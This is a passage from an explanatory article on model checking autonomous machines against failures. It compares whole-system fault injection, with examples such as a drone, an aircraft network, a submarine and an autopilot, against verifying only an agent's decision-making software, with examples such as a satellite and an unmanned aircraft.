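If the solver finds no violation within k steps, one may still occur at step k + 1. On the drone, k = 3 is enough for a complete check because no state is more than three steps from the start. In a large model, an engineer usually cannot tell what bound is enough, and timers make the necessary bound larger. If the software misbehaves only after 60 steps without a link, a search with any bound up to 60 misses the error, no matter how many failures the model allows.

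### Removing the bound by induction

Induction can turn a bounded check into a proof about runs of any length. The checker shows that the property holds in every starting state, and that no step leads from a state where it holds to one where it does not. The property then holds in all reachable states, and the checker never has to compute which states are reachable.

This works immediately on the repaired drone. In any mode, if navigation has failed, the next mode is Land. So no step can set the breach flag, and since the flag starts as false, it stays false.

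Often, though, the second part of the proof fails for a property that is true. In the unrepaired drone, a breach occurs only if the link has failed. To prove this by induction, the checker has to consider every state that satisfies the claim, including states that no run reaches. One of these is "Return, navigation failed, link working". The claim holds there because there is no breach yet, but the next step brings a breach with the link still working, so the proof fails.

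One remedy is to prove a stronger claim. If the checker adds that the drone is in Return only when its link has failed, the problem state no longer satisfies the claim, and the two statements together pass. Another remedy is to assume that the property holds in several consecutive states, all different, before the step being checked. Three such states are enough for the drone. Some number is always enough for a finite model, because a run cannot go on forever without repeating a state, but that number can be too large to be practical.

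Bozzano and Villafiorita expected induction to make satisfiability methods competitive for exhaustive checks too. xSAP later gained routines based on IC3, an algorithm that automatically finds the additional claims a proof needs by ruling out unreachable states that block the proof. A successful proof covers every failure history in the model, as an exhaustive search does.

### State explosion

Alice's driving software, from the DARPA race, had five variables with 810 combinations of values. If ten of the vehicle's subsystems could fail permanently, the joined model would have up to 810 × 1,024 = 829,440 combinations. With 30 subsystems, it would have up to about 870 billion, and storing them at only eight bytes each would take about seven terabytes. This rapid growth in states as variables are added is called state explosion. The number of reachable states may be much smaller, as with the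 drone, which could reach only nine of its 24 states, but engineers rarely know it in advance.

Bozzano and Villafiorita ran into the problem with an aircraft's secondary power system, which drives the hydraulic and electrical equipment. They built six models in increasing detail, added failures to each, and allowed every check 72 hours and one gigabyte of memory on a computer of the mid-2000s. The simplest model took less than a hundredth of a second. For the other five, they report these times for checking one safety property:

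| Model | Direct check | Reachable states computed first |
|---|---|---|
| One side, simple computers | 6 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| One side, realistic computers | 49 hours | 16 minutes |
| One side, realistic computers and mechanics | 29 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Both sides, simple computers | 6 hours | out of memory |
| Both sides, realistic computers and mechanics | out of time | out of time |

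The checking times are hard to predict from the model descriptions. Adding realistic mechanics made the direct check faster. Computing the reachable states first cut the time for one model from two days to a quarter of an hour, but ran out of memory on another. Bozzano and Villafiorita attribute the difficulty mostly to the variables for physical quantities, such as speeds, which they represented as whole numbers within a range. So the failures were probably not the main cause in these models. The hardware is now far out of date, but faster computers only raise the limit on model size, because each additional two-valued variable can double the number of states.

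### Skipping equivalent orders

A search can save work when the order of some events makes no difference. Suppose ten parts can fail, one at a time, and neither the software nor the other parts react until all ten have failed. The failures can occur in 3,628,800 orders, which together pass through 1,024 combinations of working and failed parts. Every order ends in the same state, so the checker can follow just one, through 11 states. This method is called partial-order reduction, and *Partial-Order Package for SPIN* provides it for the SPIN checker. Before skipping an order, the checker must check that the events do not affect each other and that no skipped state could violate the property.

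Failures often don't meet that condition. The drone breaches its requirement if the link fails before navigation, but not if navigation fails first, so a correct reduction has to keep both orders. In general, the checker can skip few orders when the control software is supposed to react to each failure.

The method helps when parts of a model take turns, because the same events can then happen in many orders. Burch and colleagues point out that it is not effective for models in which all parts move in the same step. The drone model and the models that xSAP takes as input all work this way.

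### From dangerous states to minimal cut sets

A counterexample shows one way a danger can arise, but safety engineers want a complete list of the failures that can cause it. They traditionally make this list by hand in a fault tree, a diagram that connects a danger to the combinations of failures behind it. A combination is a minimal cut set if all its failures together can cause the danger but no smaller selection of them can.

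Once a symbolic checker has found the reachable states, it can compute these sets with little further work. Bozzano and Villafiorita describe the procedure in their tool:

1. Compute the set of all reachable states.
2. Keep only the states in which the danger has occurred.
3. Drop all variables except the failure variables, which leaves the combinations of failures found in those states.
4. Remove every combination that contains a smaller one.

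Only one of the drone's reachable states has a breach, "Return, both failed". Dropping the mode and the breach flag leaves "navigation failed and link failed". No smaller combination of failures appears in a breach state, so the only minimal cut set is {link, navigation}.

If failures can end, the third step has to keep history variables instead, which record whether a failure has ever happened. *Automatic Generation of Minimal Cut Sets* (Kromodimoeljo and Lindsay, 2015) uses flags of this kind.

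In some systems, another failure can prevent a danger, as a second inverted bit does in the adder circuit. The Trento tool can therefore include conditions that certain parts still work, such as "the first bit is inverted, while the second bit and the adder work". Engineers can also choose the traditional analysis, which lists only failures. Its results are shorter but don't show that the second failure cancels the first.

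The list can be long. Bozzano and Villafiorita obtained more than 200 combinations for a single safety requirement of the Airbus A320's hydraulic system. A cut set is also not a full explanation. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026), which applies a formal theory of causation, concludes that minimal cut sets are not causes, although any failure in one is a cause.

### The order of failures

The cut set {link, navigation} does not include the order in which the two fail. Over 100 steps, both of the drone's subsystems fail in 10,000 histories, and fewer than half of these lead to a breach. The search distinguishes the two orders by the drone's mode, which the procedure for cut sets drops along with the other variables.

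The Trento tool attaches a counterexample to each cut set, which shows one dangerous order of failures, but other orders may be dangerous too. Bozzano and Villafiorita therefore provide a separate failure-ordering analysis. For each minimal cut set, the tool builds another model that records the order of failures, then determines which failures must come before others. It displays the result as a precedence graph, which for the drone would have one arrow, from link to navigation. xSAP can put the same information in the fault tree, using a "priority AND" gate that requires its inputs to occur in a given order.

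For the drone, the order of the failures shows the engineer where the repair is needed. The software already handles a navigation failure in Fly, and the arrow from link to navigation means that the link failed first, so the engineer needs to look at what the software does after it has lost the link.

### Checking one set of failures at a time

A series of searches can also find the cut sets. Kromodimoeljo and Lindsay start from any counterexample and list the failures in it. In one run on the A320's hydraulics, four of the 11 possible failures occurred: the second engine, the power transfer unit and two electric pumps. The checker then searches again with the other seven failures forbidden and at least one of these four left out. Any dangerous run it finds gives a smaller set, which it tests the same way. The set is minimal when the search finds no such run. The checker then excludes all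 runs that contain the whole set and looks for another counterexample, repeating the process until none remain.

This approach works for dangers that are hard to recognise from a single state, such as actions in the wrong order, because the checker needs only a temporal logic formula describing what must not happen. In earlier versions, an engineer had to rewrite the formula by hand after each discovery, which Kromodimoeljo and Lindsay call tedious and error-prone.

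*Design Time and Run Time Formal Safety Analysis using Executable Models* (Habermaier, 2017) starts from the sets of failures instead. Its framework, S#, runs models written in C# and searches their states explicitly. A set of failures is critical if the danger can occur when no failures outside the set do. S# tests the empty set first, then each single failure, then each pair, and so on. For each test it can remove all other failures from the model, which makes each search smaller.

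Adding failures to a critical set cannot make it safe, because the definition allows the additional failures to occur but does not require them to. S# can therefore skip every larger set that contains a critical one. Habermaier's example is a pressure tank with a pump, a sensor for "full", a sensor for "empty", and a timer that stops the pump if the "full" sensor does not. These four parts have 16 possible sets of failures. The tank can rupture only if the "full" sensor and the timer both fail, and S# has to test 13 sets to establish this. The tank can run empty if either the "empty" sensor or the pump fails, and S# tests only six sets because it can skip every larger set that contains either failure.

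In the worst case, n possible failures require 2ⁿ searches, or over a billion for 30 failures. But S# checks the smallest sets first, so an engineer who stops early still has a correct, though perhaps incomplete, list of critical sets. If the empty set is critical, the design is dangerous even when nothing fails.

Habermaier also found that much of the state explosion came from storing failures in the state. A failure variable can double the number of states even while the failure has no effect, for example while a broken sensor is not in use. S# can instead attach failures to the steps at which they take effect, and ignore those that change nothing at that step. This treats failures as transient by default, which also covers permanent failures because a transient failure may never end.

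He compared the two methods on three models. The first was a scaled-down version of a system that detects vehicles too tall for a road tunnel:

| Model | States with failures stored | States with failures on steps | Time with failures stored | Time with failures on steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel height control | 249 million | 1.3 million | 1.5 days | 14.2 seconds |
| Railway crossing | 116 million | 2.5 million | 12 minutes | 1.9 seconds |
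| Dialysis machine | 13 million | 0.4 million | 42 minutes | 38.2 seconds |

The tunnel model gained the most because many of its failures cannot have any effect in most situations. Habermaier notes that there is no such gain in the worst case. A machine in which every failure matters at every moment would have as many states as before.

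## The case for checking the whole system against every failure

An engineer can model a whole machine, with every subsystem free to fail, or only part of it. The case for modelling the whole machine is that people overlook combinations of failures, such as the drone losing its link and then its navigation, while a model checker doesn't need anyone to think of them. A careful person might still think of that one, because it involves only two subsystems, but nobody can go through all the combinations for 30 subsystems, let alone the orders in which they could fail. Testers are also likely to leave out the same combinations that the designers forgot.

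### Machines without an operator

The problem is worse when no human is in control, as Pecheur explains in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*. Ground controllers of a spacecraft can wait until something breaks and then decide what to do, but autonomous software needs a response to every combination of events in advance. Parts of the software also run at the same time, and their relative timing varies. The same test can therefore pass one day and fail the next, so a pass doesn't prove that the software will always handle even the tested scenario correctly.

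Extensive testing can miss a failure that depends on timing, as NASA learned with Remote Agent, an autonomous spacecraft controller. After a year of such testing, Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space One probe on 17 May 1999. A few hours later it deadlocked, meaning that parts of the program were stuck waiting, and engineers had to stop it. The timing that caused the deadlock had never occurred in testing. Remote Agent resumed two days later and met all its objectives.

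Two years before the flight, a NASA team had used the SPIN model checker on the core services of Remote Agent's executive, the component that carries out plans. The team found five errors in how concurrent parts of the program interacted. The developers considered four of them important and thought ordinary testing would have missed them. The error that stopped Remote Agent in flight was identical to one of the five, but in another part of the executive. This is good evidence for checking the whole system, since the engineers already knew about this kind of mistake and had a tool that could find it.

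No hardware broke in this incident, however, so it is better evidence for exhaustive search than for adding failures to a model. Building a model of the core services took about six weeks of work, and checking it took less than a week. Pecheur thought model checking could not handle complete applications like Remote Agent, which contain large reasoning programs.

In *Validating Requirements for Fault Tolerant Systems Using Model Checking*, Schneider, Easterbrook and colleagues (1997) checked a spacecraft controller that had to tolerate failures. They removed detail from a model of the controller until a checker could search all its states. They found three anomalies: an error in the detailed requirements and two requirements that were missing or ambiguous. Testers would have had trouble finding the last two, because they check software against its stated requirements. Three anomalies in one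 controller is a small result, but the researchers found them before considering whether the code was correct.

### Exhaustive fault simulation

A checker can only combine the failures in its model, so it misses any failure mode the engineer forgot, just as testing misses any scenario the tester forgot. *Model Checking a Fault-Tolerant Startup Algorithm* (Steiner, Rushby and colleagues, 2004) reduced this problem by describing a broken component only by what it can send to the rest of the system, a method it called "exhaustive fault simulation".

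They applied it to the Time-Triggered Architecture, a communication network for safety-critical functions in cars and aircraft. Each computer on the network, or node, transmits in its own slot of a repeating schedule. Each of the network's two channels has a central hub that blocks messages outside their proper slots. The schedule works only if the nodes agree on the time, which they don't just after powering up. A node that has heard nothing for a while therefore sends a start message, and the others set their clocks by it. Two nodes may do this at once, and a broken node may do it at the wrong moment or under another node's name. One of the hubs may be broken too.

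In each slot, a broken node can put one of six things on a channel:

1. nothing;
2. a correct start message;
3. a correct regular message;
4. noise;
5. an incorrect start message;
6. an incorrect regular message.

With two channels, this gives 6 × 6 = 36 possible outputs per slot, and the broken node can send any of them in each slot, with a new choice each time. The cause, whether a cracked joint or a programming error, makes no difference because only the output reaches the other nodes. Steiner and colleagues could also restrict the broken node with a setting they called the fault degree. At degree 1, the node can only be silent. At degree 3, it can send any of the first three items on each channel, and at degree 6, any of the six.

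Three nodes may need up to 16 slots to start. A broken node can fill these with 36¹⁶ sequences of outputs, or about 8 × 10²⁴. For five nodes and 30 slots, the number is about 5 × 10⁴⁶. But many sequences lead to the same states. In one version of the model, Steiner and colleagues counted about 1.08 billion reachable states for three nodes, 509 billion for four and 259 trillion for five. They used a symbolic checker on a 2.8 GHz computer with two gigabytes of memory. With the fault degree at 6, or with a broken hub in the last row, it took these times:

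| Requirement | 3 nodes | 4 nodes | 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes that have started agree on the time | 62 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Every working node eventually starts | 3.8 minutes | 21 minutes | 11.5 hours |
| Nodes start within the worst-case time | 48 seconds | 15 minutes | 75 minutes |
| When a node has started, the working hub is running too | 57 seconds | 83 seconds | 71 minutes |

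All the requirements held. Adding kinds of failure increased the checking time less than adding nodes did. With four nodes, checking the first requirement took 44 seconds at degree 1 and 251 seconds at degree 5, although the number of possible outputs per slot rose from 1 to 25.

The checks were fast enough to use during design. The designers had a rule that each node ignores the first start message it receives and sets its clock only by a later one. To find out whether the rule was necessary, they removed it from a model with four nodes and one broken hub. The checker returned this counterexample:

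1. Nodes 2 and 3 power up one slot apart.
2. They send start messages that collide.
3. The working hub picks node 2's message and passes it to all the nodes and to the other hub.
4. The broken hub passes node 3's message to the working hub and to nobody else.
5. Nodes 1 and 4 have received only one start message, so they set their clocks by it and begin normal operation.
6. The working hub has received two different messages. It treats them as a collision and does not join the nodes that have started.

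The broken hub can now hide the running nodes from the rest of the network, and those other nodes may start a second group synchronized to a different time. To find this, a tester would have had to think of a broken hub that is silent towards every node but still relays one message to the other hub, in the same slot as a collision. This run is the paper's best support for the claim that people overlook such scenarios. Restoring the rule fixed the problem.

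Steiner and colleagues also used the checker to find the longest possible start-up time. They set a short time limit, had the checker look for a run that exceeded it, and raised the limit until no such run remained. With a broken node, the worst case is seven rounds of the schedule minus five slots, which is 23 slots for four nodes. They also tried to reduce the number of states by giving a broken node one fixed state once the hubs had shut it out, since its behaviour no longer mattered. On most models this made no difference or slowed the checker, but one check on six nodes finished in 8.5 hours with the fixed state and had not finished after 51 hours without it.

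The checks are exhaustive only for the failures in the model, and some of the limits on those failures rest on engineering arguments outside it. A broken hub in the model cannot create a correct message, because the real hub lacks the hardware to compute the checksum that a valid message needs. The checks also leave out cases in which nodes start while only a broken hub is running, which engineers are supposed to prevent by switching on the hubs before the nodes. Time in the model advances in whole slots, because early versions with continuous time could handle only a few simple kinds of failure. Steiner and colleagues could not prove that this simplification was sound, but they gained confidence in it by removing protective mechanisms from the model and confirming that the checker always found the failures they expected.

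### A submarine with thirteen failures

In 2011, Ezekiel and colleagues applied the fault injectors described earlier to a model of an entire vehicle, the research submarine Autosub6000, rather than just the start-up procedure. The submarine can travel 1,000 kilometres without support and has spent 24 hours under Arctic sea ice, where it was out of contact with its ship and could not have been rescued if something went wrong.

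The researchers started from an engineering model of about 15,000 lines in Simulink, a widely used design tool, and translated it automatically into the language of the model checker MCMAS. The translated model had 27 agents, representing mission control, the battery monitor, the echosounder, obstacle avoidance, the emergency abort system, other parts of the submarine, the sea, and a person watching from the ship. They worked with the submarine's engineers to choose 13 failures to inject and to write 85 specifications. The model has about 6.2 × 10²⁷ combinations of values, of which about 4.7 × 10¹⁰ are reachable. MCMAS verified all the specifications in just under two hours, using about 203 megabytes of memory.

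One specification concerns what happens when the battery runs low. In simplified notation it reads

AG ((¬appears faulty ∧ power was low) → AF mission terminated)

or in words, if the battery has run low and the submarine does not look faulty to the person on the ship, mission control eventually enters a state that ends the mission. This held. "Power was low" has a narrow meaning in the formula: the failure has occurred and the injector can no longer inject it. The specification therefore requires nothing in a run where the injector stays free to act for ever, which avoids the difficulty with endless interference that Wayne ran into.

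Another specification is about what mission control can know, which MCMAS expresses with the operator K. In MCMAS, an agent knows a fact in a given state if the fact is true in every reachable state where the agent's own variables have the same values. If two histories leave mission control with identical variables, it cannot tell them apart.

Five failures can lead to the mission-ending state. The battery may run low, or obstacle avoidance may fail in one of four ways, for example by taking too long or by retreating too many times. The specification requires that whenever mission control is in this state, it knows that at least one of the five has occurred but doesn't know that any particular one has. This specification held too. Ezekiel and colleagues count the result as evidence that the submarine can diagnose these failures. The result also proves that mission control cannot distinguish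 a low battery from a failure to avoid an obstacle. Engineers who wanted different responses to the two would have to give mission control more information.

A test cannot show that an agent knows something in this sense. A tester can see what happened in one run, but would also need to know every other history that could have left the same values in the agent's variables. A model of mission control alone wouldn't be enough either, since those histories depend on the battery, the echosounder and the sea. Other specifications in the study covered how knowledge passes between agents. One required that once the echosounder knows it has detected an object, the obstacle-avoidance strategy always comes to know that there is something to avoid. Questions like these can't be answered from any single part, which is a good reason to model the whole vehicle.

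The study is weaker evidence that checkers find mistakes in real vehicles. Ezekiel and colleagues report five specifications in detail, and all five held. The bugs they mention came from their own oversights in building the model. People chose the 13 failures, and some, such as detecting an object ahead, are events in the sea rather than breakdowns. The checker covered the combinations and timings of the failures on that list. If a fourteenth failure could also end the mission, mission control would no longer know that one of the five mission-ending failures on the list had occurred.

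### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Chrszon, Maurer and colleagues (2025) used only parts of this approach in *Model Checking of Spacecraft Operational Designs*. They modelled how a satellite and its subsystems switch between operating modes. Their tool automatically translates the design for several model checkers so that engineers without training in model checking can use it during early design. They varied the number of subsystems and how the subsystems communicate, searched for states in which the satellite gets stuck, and called the results promising.

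They did not inject failures, and their method can remove states that a failure would produce. Engineers can declare that certain combinations of modes must never occur, such as a spacecraft in its operating mode with its payload switched off. The tool then deletes these states, on the assumption that the finished satellite will prevent them. But a payload that lost power during an operation would produce that combination. To study failures, engineers would have to keep such states in the model and check what the satellite does next.

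Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*, injected failures into the sensors of a civil aircraft's autopilot. In their main test, the autopilot has to start climbing at 2.5 metres per second. It must come within 5% of that speed in ten seconds and stay there, without overshooting too far or responding too slowly. The sensors for vertical speed and airspeed may become noisy, or their readings may drift towards zero. With one sensor for each quantity, even a slow drift in either kept the autopilot from holding the right speed.

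Bozzano and colleagues then gave the aircraft three sensors for each quantity and a voter that compares them. If exactly one pair of readings agrees within a set margin, the voter passes on that pair's average. Otherwise it averages all three. With one faulty sensor in the vertical-speed group and one in the airspeed group, all four requirements held. With two faulty sensors in the same group, the voter can no longer recover the correct value. If both drift at the same rate, for example, their readings agree, and the voter passes on their average instead of the healthy sensor's reading.

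The model checker generated scenarios covering the chosen combinations of faulty sensors, and a simulator with a realistic aircraft ran them to produce these verdicts. For the version with three sensors, Bozzano and colleagues report one noise level and one slow drift rate per quantity. The tests therefore cover every chosen combination, but only a sample of the physical behaviour. Simulation allowed a more realistic aircraft than a checker could easily search, but it can't guarantee, as an exhaustive check would, that all the autopilot's behaviour has been examined.

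### When everything fails

A drone will fall if its motors, battery and computer have all stopped. So if every subsystem in the model can fail, and the requirement is that the drone never crashes, the check will fail however good the software is.

The usual remedy is to limit the number of failures. Steiner and colleagues let one component fail, either a node or a hub, because the network's designers claimed only that it would tolerate one. Such a limit also makes the search smaller. Of the roughly one billion combinations of failures among 30 subsystems, only 466 contain two or fewer.

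The drone shows what such a limit can cost. Suppose that a subsystem may fail only while the other still works, and that both may not fail in the same step. The faulty controller, which ignores navigation while the drone returns home, then has five reachable states:

- Fly, with nothing failed;
- Fly, with navigation failed;
- Fly, with the link failed;
- Land, with navigation failed;
- Return, with the link failed.

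None of them is a breach, so the controller passes. The software still contains the error, but the checker never reaches it because the link failure has used up the allowance of failures. An engineer who saw only the verdict would have no reason to look at how the software behaves after a link failure.

It also matters whether "one failure" means one in the whole flight or one at any given moment. The two limits are equivalent if failures are permanent, but not if subsystems can recover. For example, the link might fail, sending the drone into Return, and then recover before navigation fails. The software ignores the navigation failure, as before, and the drone breaches its requirement even though only one subsystem was broken at a time.

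| Failures allowed | Reachable states | Faulty controller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | passes |
| One in the whole flight, permanent | 5 | passes |
| One at a time, each of which may end | 12 | fails |
| Any, permanent | 9 | fails |

A limit on failures can also follow the system's structure. The autopilot has 15 sensors in five groups of three. Allowing one faulty sensor per group gives 1,024 combinations, including some with five faulty sensors, and the voters are designed to tolerate all of them. Allowing two faulty sensors anywhere gives only 121 combinations, but in 15 of these both faulty sensors are in the same group, where the voter can fail. When a single event can break several parts, the limit should count that event as one failure.

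### A state that is safe without power or control

Designers can sometimes remove the need for a limit by giving the machine a state that stays safe when nothing works. A train's air brakes come on when the brake pipe loses pressure, so the train stops if it loses all power and control. Engineers can then let everything else fail in the model and check that the train always stops and stays stopped.

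The drone in the example has no such condition. Its Land mode needs motors and a computer, neither of which can fail in the model. A parachute that opens when the power fails would help, but parachutes can fail too. The modeller would then have to give the parachute a failure variable or explain why it doesn't need one, so the model would still rest on some assumption about what keeps working. That assumption may be much easier to defend for a spring or a valve than for a computer running thousands of lines of code.

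Whether a condition is safe also depends on where the machine is and what it is doing. A submarine that floats to the surface when everything stops is easy to recover in open water, but under an ice shelf it would be trapped. A spacecraft in trouble can often switch off most of its equipment and wait for instructions from Earth, but not while it is landing on Mars. The environment model has to include the places and times where the usual safe condition is dangerous. Otherwise the check can pass even though a failure during the hardest part of the mission would endanger the machine.

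### Cut sets instead of a verdict

Engineers can also have the checker list the minimal cut sets instead of giving a yes or no answer. The drone has only one, {link, navigation}. It contains two failures, so the drone survives any single failure, as the limited check also showed. Engineers also learn which pair of failures defeats the drone. The checker leaves the failure of every subsystem off the list because it contains that pair.

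This shortening loses no information as long as a dangerous combination stays dangerous when more parts fail. *Actual causality in fault trees* calls this property coherence, and standard fault trees always have it because they contain no negations. Real systems may lack it, as the adder circuit does. An engineer who reads only the minimal cut sets of such a system may count a harmless combination as dangerous, but that mistake is on the cautious side.

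For a whole-system check, a list of cut sets (combinations of failures that together make the system fail) is more useful than a single pass or fail, since every large machine has at least one. Ezekiel and colleagues left cut-set analysis of Autosub6000 to future work, although their fault-injection tool could already generate fault trees. But the list can be long, as it was for the Airbus A320's hydraulics. Engineers then have to decide which combinations justify a design change, and the list gives them little help beyond the number of failures in each.

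## The case for checking only the decision-making software

To check a whole machine, engineers also have to model its surroundings, such as the sea around a submarine or the traffic around a car. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, argue that such a model can be made more precise but never perfect, so nobody can be certain what effect an action will have in the real world. Engineers can still prove what the control software will choose, given the information it has.

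Fisher and colleagues compare checking only the decision-making software with how people judge a pilot. Aircraft certifiers usually assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe, and they seldom examine the pilot's choices further. When software replaces the pilot, engineers can examine every choice it might make. Fisher and colleagues consider it most crucial to establish that the software never chooses an option that is unsafe according to its own information. An accident could then come only from wrong or incomplete information.

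Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2014) add a practical reason in *Practical verification of decision-making in agent-based autonomous systems*. A model of the whole system contains many assumptions about the world, often hidden in its code. People who rely on the result may never learn of them, and even the modellers may overlook some. Dennis and colleagues want each assumption written out as part of the statement they prove.

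### Beliefs, goals and plans

The method suits machines with layered software. A lower layer handles continuous control, such as holding an aircraft on a heading. An upper layer decides where to go and what to do when something breaks, and it rarely needs exact numbers. On the satellite that Dennis and colleagues checked, the lower layer works with readings such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, while the upper layer receives only messages such as "thruster x is broken". The upper layer has a limited set of possible inputs, so a checker can try them all.

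Fisher and colleagues write the upper layer as a rational agent, a program with explicit reasons for its choices. It has three main parts:

- beliefs, which are the information it currently holds and may be false;
- goals, which are the things it has to bring about;
- plans, which are rules for what to do when a certain event occurs and certain conditions hold.

The word "belief" is a metaphor for an entry in a list, which the program can add or delete. When the entry "thruster x is broken" appears and the thruster is using the first of its two fuel lines, one of the satellite's plans makes the agent switch it to the second. If the thruster is already on the second line, a different plan makes the agent abort the manoeuvre. An engineer can trace each choice back to the beliefs and plan behind it, which is much harder with a neural network.

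### Checking the program itself

The drone's control software was a table of modes written for the example. Checking that table would miss any mistakes programmers made when turning it into code. Program model checking avoids this by running the actual program.

Fisher and colleagues use a checker called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which extends a program model checker for Java. They write their agents in Gwendolen, a language that runs on Java. During a check, a small test program replaces the sensors and the lower layer and chooses the agent's inputs at random. AJPF follows every possible result of each random choice and reports any run that violates the property being checked.

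*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends this kind of agent for a robot's main decisions, because AJPF checks the code that will run in operation. The checks run before operation, so they don't slow the robot down. But they take a long time, and Dennis and colleagues call this their most urgent problem.

### From facts to beliefs

A safety property for a whole machine has the form AG ¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with

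AG B ¬bad

where B stands for "the agent believes that". They put this in words as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". The formula is slightly stricter than the words, because an agent with no belief either way satisfies the words but not the formula. In both versions, the checker only has to look at the agent's list of beliefs, so it needs no model of where the machine is or what is around it.

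Liveness properties change in the same way. "The satellite eventually reaches its position" becomes "the agent eventually believes the satellite is in position". For the drone, the requirement to land when navigation has failed becomes a requirement to land whenever the agent believes navigation has failed.

### The four steps

Fisher and colleagues divide the work into four steps:

1. Model the agent's behaviour and describe its interface, meaning the inputs it can receive and the outputs it can send.
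2. Check the agent in an unrestricted environment, which can send it any combination of those inputs.
3. Add facts about the environment as explicit logical assumptions, and use them to prove more about the whole machine.
4. If the agent changes, revise the first step. If engineers learn more about the environment, revise the third.

The unrestricted environment is an over-approximation, a model that allows every behaviour of the real system and perhaps more. In a check of a cruise-control agent, for example, the agent could receive input that the driver is braking and accelerating at once. Dennis and colleagues point out that allowing such input may not be excessive, because a faulty sensor could send contradictory data.

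With an unrestricted environment, the model also needs no failure variables for anything outside the agent. A broken radio or thruster can influence the agent's choices only through its inputs, and the checker already tries every possible input. Steiner and colleagues used the same idea when they described a broken network node only by what it could send. On the drone, the checker would at some point tell the software that the link had failed and then that navigation had failed, and it would find that the software stays in Return. This would require no model of the radio, the navigation unit or the flight. However, the method doesn't cover a failure of the computer that runs the agent, which could change the agent's behaviour directly.

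A simple search-and-rescue example shows what the third step adds. A robot searches a grid of nine squares for a survivor of an earthquake. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a survivor, it eventually believes it has visited every square. This doesn't prove that the robot finds anyone. For that, Dennis and colleagues had to assume that:

- the robot believes it sees the survivor exactly when both are in the same square;
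- the robot is always in the square where it believes it is;
- the survivor stays still.

It then follows that the robot finds the survivor. If the survivor can move, the proof fails, because the two might never be in the same square at the same time. Anyone who reads the result can see that it depends on the survivor staying still and judge whether that is realistic.

The third step also lets engineers check several agents separately. Dennis and colleagues added a second robot that lifts rubble once the first has reported a survivor. Checking a property of the two robots together took 78 seconds and 254 states, while checking one property of each took 25 seconds in total and 80 states. The joint result then followed, assuming that messages between the robots always arrive.

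### A satellite with thrusters that can break

The satellite study is a harder test, because the researchers had written the software for another project without planning to verify it. Several small satellites fly in formation in low orbit, where each is in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass. Each satellite has thrusters along the x, y and z axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines. The agent's task is to take the middle position in a line.

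Dennis and colleagues began with thrusters that never break. They assumed that whenever the agent asks for a route, it eventually believes it has one, and that whenever it follows the route, it eventually believes it has arrived. Under these assumptions, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position. When they dropped the first assumption, so that route planning could fail, they could prove only that the agent either takes up its position or never believes it has a route.

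Next, they let all three thrusters break. AJPF proved that if planning and movement succeed, the agent eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. This is a weak result, because it doesn't require the agent to do anything about the broken thruster. To prove that the agent still reaches its position, they had to add two assumptions:

- **Repairs work:** whenever the agent switches a thruster's fuel line, it eventually believes that the thruster works again.
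- **No break is beyond repair:** once the agent believes that a thruster is broken, it never believes that it has aborted the manoeuvre because of thruster failure.

The stronger property then has the form

(planning works ∧ movement works ∧ repairs work ∧ no break is beyond repair) → ◊ B in position

where ◊ means "sooner or later in this run". The whole statement has to be true of every run. The checks took these times on a laptop:

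| What the agent eventually believes | Thrusters that may break | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is in position | none | 33 | 12 seconds |
| It is in position, or a thruster is broken | x, y and z | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |
| It is in position, given the two added assumptions | x | 2,754 | 9 minutes 4 seconds |

The last check was faster because only one thruster could break. Dennis and colleagues couldn't include the other two because the assumptions about them made the problem too large to construct in a reasonable time, so the stronger result doesn't cover two thrusters breaking at once.

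The second added assumption is also risky. It is meant to exclude damage that no agent could repair, but aborting is the agent's own decision. If a programming error made the agent abort after a break it could have repaired, that run would violate the assumption, so the property would count as true for it and the check would pass. Wayne's number-changing machine similarly passed because its requirement never applied. An assumption about the fuel lines alone would have been safer.

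To keep the search small, Dennis and colleagues placed some limits on the environment. They treated the agent's reasoning as instantaneous and let inputs change only when the agent acted. The checks would therefore miss an error that occurs only when a thruster breaks while the agent is reasoning.

Even so, the method found errors that tests had missed. The team had tested the software in simulation, with a program called a "gremlin" that inserted hardware failures at chosen points, and on physical models in a laboratory. Model checking then revealed situations the agent had no suitable plan for. In one, the agent had already aborted when it learned that another thruster had broken. In another, a repaired thruster was reported broken again. The team added plans for both.

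### Rules of the Air for an unmanned aircraft

Pilots have to follow written rules, so a program that replaces them can be checked against those rules. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues wrote an agent that flies a simulated unmanned aircraft from one airport to another. The agent repeatedly requests updates from its subsystems, including the fuel gauge, the route planner, the link to air traffic control and a sensor that detects other aircraft.

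They checked 23 properties. Some, such as never taxiing without permission, came from the UK's Rules of the Air. Others came from interviews with experts about airmanship, meaning what a competent pilot does without a written rule, such as checking the fuel before taxiing. For most checks, they assumed the sensors were always accurate.

Translating the rules into properties of the agent removed much of their content. One rule requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. It was translated into the property that whenever the agent believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes that it has entered the "emergency avoid" phase. The same formula stands for two other rules about collisions. The route planner and the flight controls handle the turn itself, and the check leaves them out. The formula also sets no deadline, so an agent that reacted a minute too late would still satisfy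 it.

The most useful result came from a more ordinary property, which required the agent to eventually delete every belief about its fuel level. AJPF found a violation in under six minutes. The agent received a new fuel reading at three points in a flight but deleted the old one at only two, so it could hold two different beliefs about its fuel level at once and approve a route that needed more fuel than it had. Simulated flights had not revealed the error because the aircraft always carried enough fuel. Webster and colleagues added the missing deletion, and the new check passed after 1 hour, 58 minutes and 46 seconds.

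Some rules involve physical quantities, which an environment made only of messages doesn't contain. To check the rule that an aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from others, Webster and colleagues built a second environment with positions, speeds and headings. In it, an intruder flew straight at the aircraft at the same altitude. The checker tried about a thousand different ranges for the detection sensor, and the rule held in all of them.

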